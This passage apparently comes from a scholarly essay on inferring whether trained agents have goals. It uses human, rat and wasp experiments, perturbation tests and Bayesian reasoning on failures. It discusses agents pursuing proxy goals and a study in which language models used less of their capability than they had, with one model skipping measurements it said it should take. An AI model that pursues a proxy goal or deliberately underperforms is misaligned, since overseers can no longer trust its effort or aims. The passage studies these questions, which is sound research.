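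In the full model, agents can learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. With the same 57 parameters for all 298 agents in a larger set, the model predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried, including one that considered only the last stage of training. It also worked for agents trained in two stages when they had fitted it only to agents trained in one. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order mattered less than one might expect.

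This makes the missing premise look even less plausible. Someone who tested one of these agents only on its latest target could miss a preference it acquired millions of steps earlier. But the predictions are probably less reliable for any individual agent than for the whole group. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that a different seed alone can change which object an agent goes for. The two studies also used different networks and mazes. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had seen with the yellow gem.

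## People and animals that have goals also fail

The first step of the argument from failure is that an agent with goal G keeps attaining G while G remains attainable. Testing this on game-playing agents risks circular reasoning, because people disagree about whether those agents have goals. People and other animals are a better test because we have plenty of other evidence that they have goals. If they also fail after changes that leave their goals attainable, the first step is false as stated.

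### A platform game with unfamiliar pictures

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player has to collect a key and then reach a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. A wrong step kills the player and restarts the game. They changed how the game looked or handled, but kept the underlying structure, the reward and the shortest route the same. For each version they recruited 120 new people online and told them to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, without explaining what finishing involved. They paid people for completing the game, so most of the players presumably wanted to complete it.

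| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need alternating left and right presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures (spikes look like ice cream, ladders like fire) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
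| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues removed | 20 | 40 |

In the version with plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key before the door, whereas nearly everyone did in the original. If we had scored them on whether they went for the key, we might have concluded that most of them had no interest in it, when they just didn't know which block it was.

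In the hardest version, the players' paths looked almost completely random. So many people gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. A measure like MEG, which measures how much better a goal predicts someone's moves than guessing does, would probably have given these players a score close to zero while they were searching, even though they were searching because they wanted to finish.

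Dividing the average deaths by the average minutes gives between 1.7 and 2.6 deaths a minute for every version in the table, including the original. So the players don't seem to have become much clumsier, but they spent far longer not knowing where to go.

The new pictures made these people's lifelong knowledge of ladders, keys and fire useless. None of them had learned the original game first, so the experiment doesn't show a trained skill collapsing. The closest evidence for that is an anecdote from Dubey and colleagues, who had played an earlier version of the game hundreds of times. When they also reversed gravity and reassigned the keyboard keys at random, they found the game extremely hard to finish.

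They also compared people with a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game. New pictures doubled the time people needed, from just under one minute to two. The agent, which learned each version from scratch with an extra incentive to explore, needed about four million actions for each. In further tests, it slowed noticeably only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, because it had no other expectations about how things should look.

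People can also pursue the wrong thing because of what they expect. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space around her. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players' low scores don't show that they had no goal.

### Reversed keys, slips and quick glances

A hand-built Breakout program pushes its paddle into the wall and leaves it there when someone reverses its controls. Dubey and colleagues reversed the arrow keys for another group of players, who took about 3 minutes to finish the game and died significantly more often than players of the original version. Players took about as long when the screen was turned on its side, so that things fell sideways.

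A similar thing happens to people who put on prism glasses that shift everything they see to one side. At first they reach past the cup they want. With practice they get it right, and when they take the glasses off they miss in the opposite direction for a while. They want the cup throughout, and all that changes is how they translate what they see into a movement. Goggles that turn the view upside down are harder, and people may need days to move around comfortably in them. (Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent, which got stuck when they turned its view upside down, had no such opportunity to learn.)

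People also fail when nothing is wrong with their eyes, their beliefs or their skills. For example, a driver who knows the way to the shops sets out for them on a Saturday but takes her usual weekday turn to work. Psychologists call this an *action slip*, and Donald Norman and James Reason are known for collecting and classifying such mistakes.

This is a problem even for the repaired version of the first step, which says that an agent attains its goal if it sees the change, its expectations still hold and it can carry out the actions. The driver met all three conditions and still went the wrong way. That step needs a fourth condition, that the goal rather than a habit is controlling the behaviour at the time. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) argue that psychologists have wasted effort on a false choice between behaviour that is completely goal-directed and behaviour that goals can't influence.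 If people's behaviour is a mixture of the two, a single failure may show only whether a goal or a habit was in control at the time.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether people make a kind of mistake usually associated with machines. An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a system err, often an ordinary photograph with small, carefully calculated changes. The researchers altered photographs so that ten vision networks would mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. To bring the networks a little closer to human vision, they added a layer that blurs a picture towards its edges, as the eye does.

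Then 38 people saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons to say what they had seen. The researchers added the same kind of alteration upside down to some pictures, to check whether any such interference made them harder to recognise. In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, a viewer might have to choose "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog".

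The alterations did influence people's answers. With such a short exposure, people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a slight bias toward one answer can show up in the results. Elsayed and colleagues kept the alterations small enough that someone with unlimited time would still see a cat. The finding is therefore weak evidence that human and machine vision are alike, but quite good evidence that people can fail in this way while pursuing a goal. The person who pressed "dog" was trying to answer correctly, and would have done so with a longer look.

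### Rats that ran into walls

Carr and Watson (1908), in *Orientation in the White Rat*, trained rats to run a wooden maze to a food-box until they ran it automatically. The researchers then sawed the maze into three sections. Removing the middle section shortened four of the alleys but kept the same turns in the same order. Before removing it, they had seven rats run the sawn maze at its full length for a week, to rule out the smell of the cuts as an explanation for how the rats behaved in the shortened maze.

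A rat called Female III ran into the end wall of the first shortened alley "with all her strength", staggered, and needed another nine feet to recover. Her fourth run was perfect, but on her fifth, the next day, she hit the same wall so hard that her whole body landed against it. After bumping into a wall several times, rats often turned too early and hit the inside corner, and some began running into a nearby dead end. The average time for a run was about 13 seconds once the rats had mastered the short maze, and 27 seconds at its worst. The disturbance took an average of sixteen runs to disappear, which is often enough for rats to learn a maze of this difficulty from scratch.

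Three weeks later, Carr and Watson put the middle section back. The rats tried to turn through a solid wall where the first turn had been in the short maze. They also ran, often at full speed, into dead ends that lay at the old distances.

Carr and Watson concluded that the rats steered by the feel of their own movements, so that running a certain distance triggered the next turn. Maier (1935), in *The Analysis of Maze Learning*, also counted the experiment as positive evidence for this. The failure was predictive, in the sense used for the Breakout program, because the rats' movements were right for the alleys' old length.

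The six sighted rats had almost no trouble with one of the four shortened alleys. In 120 runs they touched its end wall lightly twice and hesitated three times, while the one blind rat ran into it hard. Carr and Watson said they couldn't explain this result. They rejected the explanation that the alley resembled the first alley of the maze, because the resemblance should have helped the blind rat too. Walton (1930) mistakenly criticised them for accepting that explanation. It is hard to believe that the rats wanted food at one corner and lost interest at the other three, so the lack of a goal is a poor explanation for the collisions.

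Sceptics can also cite these rats, because running that is so automatic may be a habit. The rats certainly wanted food, but Carr and Watson had no test, such as outcome devaluation, to find out whether they were running to get it. In 1964, Stoltz and Lott reported that trained rats would run past food placed in their path, which suggests that well-practised running can stop being directed at the food it once led to. The rats are therefore good evidence that an animal with goals can fail at something it does every day, but weaker evidence that an action can fail this way while it is aimed at food. The players in Dubey and colleagues' experiment are a better example of that, because they spent the whole time looking for a way to finish.

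### The wasp and the cricket

A story that cognitive scientists have long told about a wasp resembles the argument from failure. A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In the story, she did this forty times without ever pulling the cricket straight in. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

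*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket forty times while she checked her burrow, and that she had repeated the check each time. But when Fabre tried this on another colony of the same species, the wasps took the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a single wasp of another species over several days, and she also stopped checking each time, after four to seven rounds. A popular science book of 1931 reported Fabre's forty repetitions and the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, whose 1963 version of the story is the one cognitive science adopted, listed that book among his references but left out the Peckhams' result.

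The most systematic test that Keijzer found is Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different places around the entrance, one after another. Twelve wasps went back in to check all fifteen times, ten took the prey in before the procedure ended, and five gave up looking for it. The other four didn't finish for various reasons.

Even the twelve wasps that never broke the loop don't show that the repetition is mindless. According to Brockmann, prey easily gets stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards, so going through the whole routine probably helps. Walter Teschner found that some wasps of a related genus use the trip inside to turn round, and need to learn a new movement to do without it. A pilot who restarts her checklist after every interruption isn't being mindless either. These findings help explain what the repetition is good for, but neither they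 nor the ten wasps that broke out of the loop show that a wasp has any representation of a well-stocked burrow.

Keijzer also suggests why people keep repeating the story. We sort things into agents and mechanisms almost automatically, and an animal that an experimenter can control completely seems to change from an agent into a mechanism. He cites a study in which a moving display no longer looked alive to people once they could start it themselves. If he is right, watching someone break an Atari agent by recolouring its paddle may make the agent look mindless, whether or not it has goals.

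### Recovery as a test

One objection is that people and rats fail at first, but then slow down, explore, and usually get back to what they were doing. The human players in the study by Delfosse and colleagues, for example, mostly scored higher on the altered games. A frozen policy keeps making the same mistake. So perhaps the first step should be that an agent with goal G, given some time, gets back to G.

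Success on the first attempt depends on what the agent already knows. A test of recovery is better because it gives the agent a chance to find out what it doesn't know. For example, within two minutes hardly anyone could have finished the hardest version that Dubey and colleagues tested.

People who defend game-playing agents usually say that the agents can't recover because the experimenters have fixed their weights. Many of these agents also can't tell that they have been failing. The PPO agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained saw only four frames at a time, less than a second of play, so nothing in their input showed that they had missed the last ten balls. A man who can't form new memories might likewise keep going to the old cupboard for a teacup after his daughter has moved the cups, but it would be wrong to conclude that he doesn't want tea.

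An agent with no memory and fixed weights will hardly ever recover, whether or not it has the goal, so its failure to recover is almost no evidence either way. But a defender who relies on this reply gives up recovery as evidence that the agent has goals, and recovery is the best such evidence we have for people and animals. The reply also doesn't cover every agent with fixed weights, because one that keeps a record of what has happened can still change its behaviour. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent could observe the penalties it was collecting, and it still followed the anti-expert. That is stronger evidence against its having the goal of avoiding penalties than a memoryless agent's failure would be, although the agent may never have learned to use penalties as a guide.

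Unfreezing the weights and training the agent on the altered game would spoil the test, because the new rewards would strengthen whatever worked, and even an agent made only of reflexes could recover this way. The rats' recovery may also have been ordinary relearning, since they found food at the end of the maze after every run and needed about as many runs as it takes to learn a new maze. Tests of outcome devaluation leave out the food for a similar reason.

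Recovery is better evidence of a goal when it happens before new rewards could have produced it. People whose arrow keys worked backwards had no score to guide them and only one reward, at the end. They noticed when they died or moved the wrong way, but they had to connect those mistakes with what they were trying to do. If an agent similarly got around a new obstacle within a single game, with no points along the way, we would have a much better reason to think it was aiming for the far side.

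### Performance and competence

Psychologists who compare different minds face a similar problem, so they distinguish what a system knows (its *competence*) from what it does when tested (its *performance*). Firestone (2020) recommends this distinction in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Babies stare longer at an object that floats unsupported in a puppet show than at one resting on a surface, so they apparently expect things to fall. They may drop their favourite toys only because they can't control their hands very well, not because they don't know the toys will fall.

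Firestone writes about knowledge, mostly in image recognition, but the distinction between competence and performance also applies to goals. A low score shows only how an agent performed, not whether it has a goal. He recommends comparing people and machines under similar constraints. The test with altered Atari games didn't do this, because only the people could learn during it. A fairer comparison would score only the first few seconds of human play, or use agents that can adapt. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns that without such precautions, critics tend to judge machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

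Researchers could wrongly explain away every failure as mere performance. Firestone's other example shows how the distinction can count against a system. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, but that might be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. To remove that obstacle, researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Since his vocal tract couldn't explain this failure, it became more reasonable to conclude that he lacked the capacity.

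The same approach has had mixed results with game-playing agents. Translating the altered images back to look like the original game fully restored the play of Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout agent, so it had failed only in performance. Masking the images didn't help Blüml and colleagues' Freeway agents cross the road when the cars were stationary. This makes it somewhat more likely that those agents never had the goal of crossing, but nobody has yet removed the other obstacles, such as their lack of experience with stationary cars.

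The failures of people and animals show that something can have a goal and still fail to attain it after a change. They give us no positive reason to think that game-playing agents have goals. We know that Dubey and colleagues' players wanted to finish because they had agreed to do it for money and kept trying, not because they died forty times. Things without goals also fail after a change, as a vending machine does when the government changes the size of a coin.

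## Which patterns of response would indicate a goal

Agents can fail after a change to their environment whether or not they have goals, so we can't tell from a single failure whether an agent has one. We can sometimes tell by comparing its behaviour across several changes, because a goal, a habit and a mistake about what is on the screen lead to different behaviour.

### Six changes and four explanations

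An agent like the simulated mouse in the maze experiments, which trained with yellow cheese that was always in the top right corner, may want the cheese or may want to reach the corner. It may not be pursuing any outcome, and only make turns triggered by how the maze looks. Or it may want the cheese but take all yellow things, and only those, for cheese. The table shows what each of these mice should do after each of six changes, assuming it remembers its last few moves and can learn about changes it experiences.

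| Change | Wants the cheese (intended goal) | Wants the corner (proxy goal) | Reflex or habit | Wants the cheese but goes by colour (misperceives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant appearance changed: the cheese turns white | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the corner | As before, unless yellow sets off the response | Ignores the cheese, goes to anything yellow |
| Target moved: cheese elsewhere in the maze | Goes to the new place | Goes to the corner | Makes the old turns, or approaches the cheese if the sight of it sets off the response | Goes to the new place |
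| Familiar obstacle in the way: a wall across the usual route | Takes another route to the cheese | Takes another route to the corner | Pushes against the wall, or keeps turning the same way | Takes another route, if it sees the wall |
| Target removed: no cheese | Searches or gives up | Goes to the corner | Makes the old turns, or does nothing if the cheese set them off | Goes to anything yellow, otherwise searches |
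| Outcome made worthless: the cheese is now harmful | Leaves the cheese alone | Goes to the corner | As before | Leaves everything yellow alone |
| Controls remapped: left and right swapped | Errs, then corrects itself and reaches the cheese | Errs, then corrects itself and reaches the corner | Goes on giving the same commands | Errs, then corrects itself and reaches something yellow |

Turning the cheese white tests a mouse's perception. A mouse that can still recognise the cheese goes to it. One that wants cheese but identifies it by colour runs past, as would one that never wanted cheese, so the failure alone does not distinguish the two. If the experimenter also puts a yellow block in the maze, a mouse that goes to the block probably mistook it for cheese or has a reflex triggered by yellow.

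If the cheese is moved, a mouse that seeks cheese will go to the cheese, while a mouse that seeks the corner will go to the corner where the cheese used to be. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested passed a version of this test when they swapped its start with its goal. A mouse acting from habit could end up in either place. If the layout of the maze triggers its turns, it will go to the old corner, and if the sight of cheese triggers an approach, it will go to the cheese.

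Blocking the mouse's usual route with a wall, while leaving a longer route open, distinguishes a goal of reaching the cheese or the corner from a habit. The wall should be of a kind the mouse has met before, so that a failure can't be explained by the wall being unfamiliar. We can't tell from this test whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or the corner unless the cheese has also been moved out of the corner.

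With no cheese in the maze, a success rate is meaningless. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* points out that a mouse walking about at random then looks no different from one pursuing cheese. The opposite problem arises if the target is a black hole, since the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns. But we can still compare the mouse's behaviour with what it did before. A corner-seeker runs to the corner exactly as it always has, while a cheese-seeker that can see the whole maze has no reason to, except perhaps to check. (The permeable wall in CoinRun was a related test, and it ruled out the wall as the agent's target.)

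If an experimenter makes the cheese harmful, a mouse that seeks cheese should stay away, while one that follows its route out of habit should keep running, as in the devaluation experiments with rats. A mouse that seeks the corner would also keep running, so an experimenter who changes only the cheese could mistake its goal for a habit. To tell the two apart, the experimenter can make the corner unpleasant as well, for instance by placing the mouse there a few times and penalising it. A mouse that seeks the corner should then stop running to it, while a habitual one should continue.

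After someone swaps left and right, every mouse goes wrong at first. A mouse that is after a particular place can see that it is getting further away and reverse its commands, but a habit keeps producing whatever command the surroundings trigger. This is close to the definition in *discovering agents*, on which agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The example there is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

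$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70,$$

compared with 0.30 if it tries to go left. Suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse now slips the wrong way three quarters of the time. Trying to go left now gets the cheese 70% of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese, and knows about the ice, should do that. It does have to know. No agent can adapt to a change that it has no way of learning about, however much it wants cheese.

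### Why following a target is not enough

A heat-seeking missile can follow an aircraft through its turns using a very simple mechanism. A sensor measures how far the hottest spot is from the centre of its view, and the fins turn the missile until the spot is back in the centre. When the missile chases a flare instead, "it turns towards heat" predicts its flight as well as "it wants aircraft and mistook the flare for one", without referring to aircraft.

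If there is a hill between a heat-seeking missile and its target, the missile flies into the hill. To get around it, the missile would have to turn away from the heat for a while, but its rule is always to turn towards heat. The missile would also carry on towards its target if the war ended in mid-flight.

A detour is therefore stronger evidence of a goal than following the target, provided that the detour is new to the agent. A well-practised detour can be a habit, like the winding route that Carr and Watson's rats ran at full speed. But if the walls are familiar and the route isn't, no reward has strengthened that sequence of moves, so the agent needs some other way of telling that the route leads to the target. *General agents contain world models* (2025) supports this with a mathematical argument that goal-directed agents must learn a model of their environment to reach a certain degree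 of flexibility. Consistent behaviour isn't enough to indicate a goal, because a policy that takes the same action in every state is also perfectly consistent.

A system can model the world without having a goal in it. A weather-forecasting program, for example, predicts rain but does not aim to produce it. Sensitivity to the outcome's current value therefore matters too. Taking a new detour shows that an agent can find its way to a place, but if the agent also changes its behaviour when the outcome loses its value, this shows that the outcome was its reason for going. A habit should persist after this loss of value because, as *Predictive representations* (2024) puts it, the experimenter devalued the outcome and not the action itself.

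*Navigation through the complex world* (2023) counts behaviour as goal-directed if it changes when either the link between action and outcome or the significance of the outcome changes. For machines, it is safer to require both. A thermostat responds when someone turns its dial down, and a robot that always follows the right-hand wall will get round many obstacles, but neither responds to both kinds of change.

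### Agents that never see their reward

Most game-playing agents receive the screen image as input but not the score. If an experimenter freezes a CoinRun agent's weights and then sets the coin's value to zero, the agent's inputs stay the same, so it has no reason to act differently. Reporting this as a failed devaluation test would be a mistake.

This isn't a problem for five of the six changes, because they alter the game itself. The experimenter freezes the network, changes the colours, the target, the walls or the controls, and records where the agent goes rather than its score. When the controls change, the agent must also be able to notice that it is moving in the wrong direction. A frozen policy with no memory usually can't, so its failure is as uninformative as its failure to recover from other changes.

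Making the outcome worthless is harder, but one option is to use the rules of the game. In the maze with keys and chests, a key is useless once the agent is holding one for every remaining chest, and in the game with monsters, a shield is useless once the monsters are gone. Both facts are visible on the screen. The agents that Langosco, Shah and their colleagues trained kept collecting keys and shields, which is some evidence against the idea that they wanted them only as a means to something else. It doesn't show that the collecting was a habit, because an agent that wants keys for their own sake would do the same.

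The agent can also learn about the outcome in a separate stage. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a machine version of the devaluation experiments. An agent would be trained to earn several rewards, one reward would be set to zero in a separate stage without announcement, and the agent would then be tested without feedback. One copy of the agent would have brief training and an identical copy long training, because a habit should appear only after long training. The experiment would also test whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome. If it doesn't, it may keep responding for a worthless outcome out of ignorance, and should do so even after brief training.

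#### A reward that drops from 4 to 1

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, had already run experiments close to this.

1. An agent trains in a world with two places that end the episode. The first, T1, pays 4 points, and the other, T2, pays 2. From most starting points, the best policy is to go to T1.
2. The experimenters lower the reward at T1 to 1. The agent now always starts in a small zone around T1 that it can't leave, so it learns about the lower reward but gets no practice at going anywhere else.
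3. The experimenters pause all learning and test the agent from starting points all over the world.

If the agent goes to T1 because of what it gets there, it should now head for T2 from almost everywhere, even though nothing in step 2 rewarded it for doing so. An identical copy that went through step 2 with the reward still at 4 would be a useful control, in case the extra training alone disturbs the network. The agent gets no signal that the reward has changed, and *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) notes that the test can evaluate almost all reinforcement learning algorithms. Wan and colleagues judge an agent only if it first came close to the best possible score in step 1. *The LoCA Regret* (2020), which introduced the original version of the test, had the same requirement.

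Wan and colleagues first tried this on a small grid with three very similar agents, each of which learned a model of the grid. All three did about equally well in step 1, but only one switched to T2. That agent kept revising its estimates of how good each square was, picking squares at random from the whole grid. One of the others revised only the estimate for the square it was standing on, so the lower reward never affected its estimates for squares outside the zone. The two that failed mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. A model-free agent, which had no model of the grid, didn't adapt either, but it scored higher than those two because it kept going to T1 and collecting 1 point.

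PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn a model from images, also adapted poorly when they had to move a simulated arm to one of two targets. This result is a reason not to treat the test as decisive, because PlaNet is the clearest example that Ngo and colleagues give of an agent that can represent goals. An agent can estimate the value of outcomes and still fail to update that estimate or use it everywhere. Passing the test is therefore good evidence of a goal, but failing it is less conclusive until someone has checked that the agent registered the change.

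#### Telling a language model

An experimenter can tell a language-model agent that an outcome is now worthless, but the model may produce the expected response by continuing a familiar kind of text, as Schulz and Scheuber argue about such experiments in general. Its training text includes many examples of people who stop working for things that have lost their value. Schulz and Scheuber suggest having language models from other developers predict the result beforehand. They tried this on a published study in which GPT-4's anxiety scores rose after stories of trauma and fell after relaxation texts, and three outside models predicted both the direction and the size of the two effects. If outside models can predict an agent's response to devaluation this easily, the response does little to show that the agent wanted the outcome. A new maze is harder to pass by continuing familiar text, because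 its best route isn't written down anywhere.

### How much a failure should count

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose we start with even odds that an agent has the intended goal. Someone recolours the screen, and 80% of agents with the goal would fail the new version, compared with 90% of agents without it. If our agent fails, the probability that it has the goal is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.9}\approx0.47,$$

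so the failure has moved us from 50% to 47%.

Now suppose that the agent has to go round a new wall, and a separate check has shown that it perceives the wall clearly. Only 20% of agents with the goal would fail, and still 90% of those without it. After a failure, the probability is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.9}\approx0.18.$$

Agents without the goal do equally badly on both tests. Failure at the wall is stronger evidence that an agent lacks the goal only because agents with the goal would rarely fail there.

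If the agent passed the recoloured version, the probability that it has a goal would rise to 67%. If it took the detour, the probability would rise to 89%. The recolouring is therefore worth trying mainly because the agent might pass.

All of these are probabilities of the *intended* goal. A mouse that takes a new detour to the corner and never gets the cheese fails the test, but its detour is strong evidence that it has a different goal, which is to reach the corner.

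A sceptic might reply that these agents don't fail just one visual test, but ten. If the ten failures were independent, each would multiply the odds by 8/9, and the probability would fall to

$$\frac{(8/9)^{10}}{1+(8/9)^{10}}\approx0.24.$$

But suppose the agent finds the ball by its colour, and the ten tests are ten new colours. After the first failure we can expect the other nine, whether or not the agent has the goal. For an agent with the goal, the probability of failing all ten is

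$$0.8\times1\times1\times\cdots\times1=0.8,$$

and for an agent without it, the same reasoning gives 0.9. The ratio is what it was after one failure, so the probability stays at 47%. Ten copies of a newspaper with the same misprint are no better evidence than one copy.

When an agent fails ten times in a changed environment, some but not all of the failures will usually share a cause. One way to find out how many do is to repair a single fault, for example by translating the new colours back into the old ones, and count the failures that disappear. Failures on detours need the same caution. If an agent's memory is too short for any long route, its failures on ten long routes don't give us ten separate reasons to think that it lacks the goal.

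### Measuring effort against ability

The 20% in the detour example depends on knowing that the agent can see the wall and manage the route. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, build this kind of check into their measure. They ask how far an agent uses the capabilities it has towards the goal it has been given:

$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{\text{actual}-\text{random}}{\text{achievable}-\text{random}}$$

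Here "actual" is the agent's average result, "random" is the average result of acting at random, and "achievable" is the best average result possible with the agent's capabilities. For example, if random towers average 15 cm, the agent's towers average 17 cm, and full use of its capabilities would give 18 cm, its score is 2/3. Even a clumsy agent scores 1 if it makes full use of its capabilities.

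Everitt and colleagues tested language models in a simulated world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each reading has a random error that is typically about 10% of the block's height. To find out how well the model can measure, they gave it a separate task in which it only had to state the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. The average height of the simulated builder's towers is their estimate of what the model could achieve.

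In the other tasks, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of roughly equal height, divide them and build the towers, or measure the blocks first and then do both. To make building the two towers harder, the researchers replaced one action in five with a random one and added an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia to one status update in five.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Most scored below the maximum on some tasks, especially those that involved gathering information. All eight took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking them and built a poor pair of towers.

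The goal-directedness scores sometimes did not match the raw results. No model was perfect at planning and building the two towers, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got very high scores because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o could build specified towers almost perfectly when that was its only task, but it did no better than the other models on the larger task, so its score was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order in all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property.

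The tendency of models to get worse as a conversation gets longer can't fully explain the shortfall. The Gemini models generally did better when they were led through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could have done.

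A low score on this test doesn't show that a model has no goal. Everitt and colleagues measured only directedness towards the goal in the prompt, and they note that earlier training may have taught models to keep their output short or finish promptly. A model that wants to finish quickly would also stop measuring early. Counting measurements can also make a model seem more diligent than it is, because some of the weaker models measured the same block repeatedly when they were stuck in a loop.

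Still, checking ability first would improve the Atari tests too. In Freeway, for example, an experimenter could test whether the agent gets past one lane of stopped cars at a time. If it managed every lane separately but not the whole road, lack of skill would be a much weaker explanation for its failure.

### Acting on a wrong model of the world

An agent can have the goal and the skill and still do the wrong thing because it is mistaken about the effects of its actions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can predict about such an agent. They assume that it chooses the action that is best for a known goal according to its own world model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment. The model may be wrong about any other environment.

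Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Its patients come in five equally common kinds, which it can't tell apart. In training, treatment 0 helps two kinds and treatment 1 helps three. The AI then moves to patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only two of the five kinds had before. Nothing in training shows how either treatment works on the other three kinds at that level. Two world models can therefore agree about everything in training and disagree about the new patients:

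| | Treatment 0 helps | Treatment 1 helps |
|---|---|---|
| Both models, in training | 40% | 60% |
| Model A, with the second drug | 20% | 80% |
| Model B, with the second drug | 80% | 40% |

In the example, model A is correct. An AI that has learned model B will switch to treatment 0 and help 20% of its patients when it could have helped 80%. An observer might conclude that the AI doesn't care about helping them, even though helping them is its only goal.

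Bellot and colleagues reason from a known goal to the choices that an agent might make, while someone who runs a perturbation test reasons from the choices back to the goal. But their result is useful in this direction too. Under their assumptions, a choice rules out the goal only if no world model that fits the training data would make that choice the best one. With two treatments and no further information about the patient, we can rule out that the AI would prefer treatment 0 if

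$$P_1(z,\text{helped})+P_0(z,\text{not helped})>1.$$

The first term is the proportion of all patients in training who had the new blood pressure $z$ and got better on treatment 1. The second is the proportion who had that blood pressure and did not get better on treatment 0. In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the AI could prefer either treatment. If 90% of the training patients had that blood pressure and both terms were 0.8, the sum would be 1.6. If the assumptions hold, an AI that then chose treatment 0 couldn't be trying to help its patients.

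An agent's failure in unfamiliar conditions may be no evidence that it lacks a goal, even though failure in familiar conditions can be strong evidence. Experience of several environments narrows the range of world models an agent could have. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows only that something has changed, and not how, we cannot rule out any choice it might make, whatever it did in training.

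Inferring what the agent believes is even harder if it may be pursuing a proxy. Without an assumption about how the proxy relates to the intended goal, the agent's behaviour in training again rules out nothing. Suppose instead that the medical AI has its own idea of health, and that it would count as healthy at least 90% of the patients who are healthy by the official measure. The data then limit what it could believe, but it could still believe that treatment 0 is better by as much as 64 percentage points, compared with 40 if it shared the official measure.

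### Whether blaming perception makes goals unfalsifiable

A critic may object that any behavior can be reconciled with a goal by supposing that the agent misperceived something or believed something false. The result about unknown changes partly supports this objection, because if an agent might believe anything about a change, its behavior is compatible with any goal. Anyone who explains a failure by misperception or false belief therefore needs evidence for that explanation other than the failure itself.

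Clinical neuropsychologists face a similar problem with people, because a low score on a memory test may come from a poor memory, a bad day or a deliberate effort to do badly. Schulz and Scheuber describe how neuropsychologists first use separate indicators to decide whether the score reflects the person's ability. One is a recognition test with two possible answers to each question. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing, so a score far below half suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. A similar check would work for agents. If an agent steps on certain squares less often when they hold an object than when they are empty, it must be detecting the object.

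The explanation that an agent failed because it misperceived its environment can be tested. If an agent fails because the paddle is now red, its play should recover when its input is altered to show the paddle in its old colour. If it doesn't recover, the colour change was not the whole problem, and anyone defending the claim that the agent has a goal needs another explanation and another test.

Once separate tests have established that an agent can see what it needs to see and do what it needs to do, several kinds of failure count against its having a particular goal:

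- The target is in plain view and easy to reach, nothing else competes for the agent's attention, and it repeatedly passes the target by.
- The agent keeps failing to get round a familiar kind of wall, although it can manage every part of the longer route when it starts from there.
- It goes on working for an outcome after learning that the outcome is worthless, while still knowing which action produces it.
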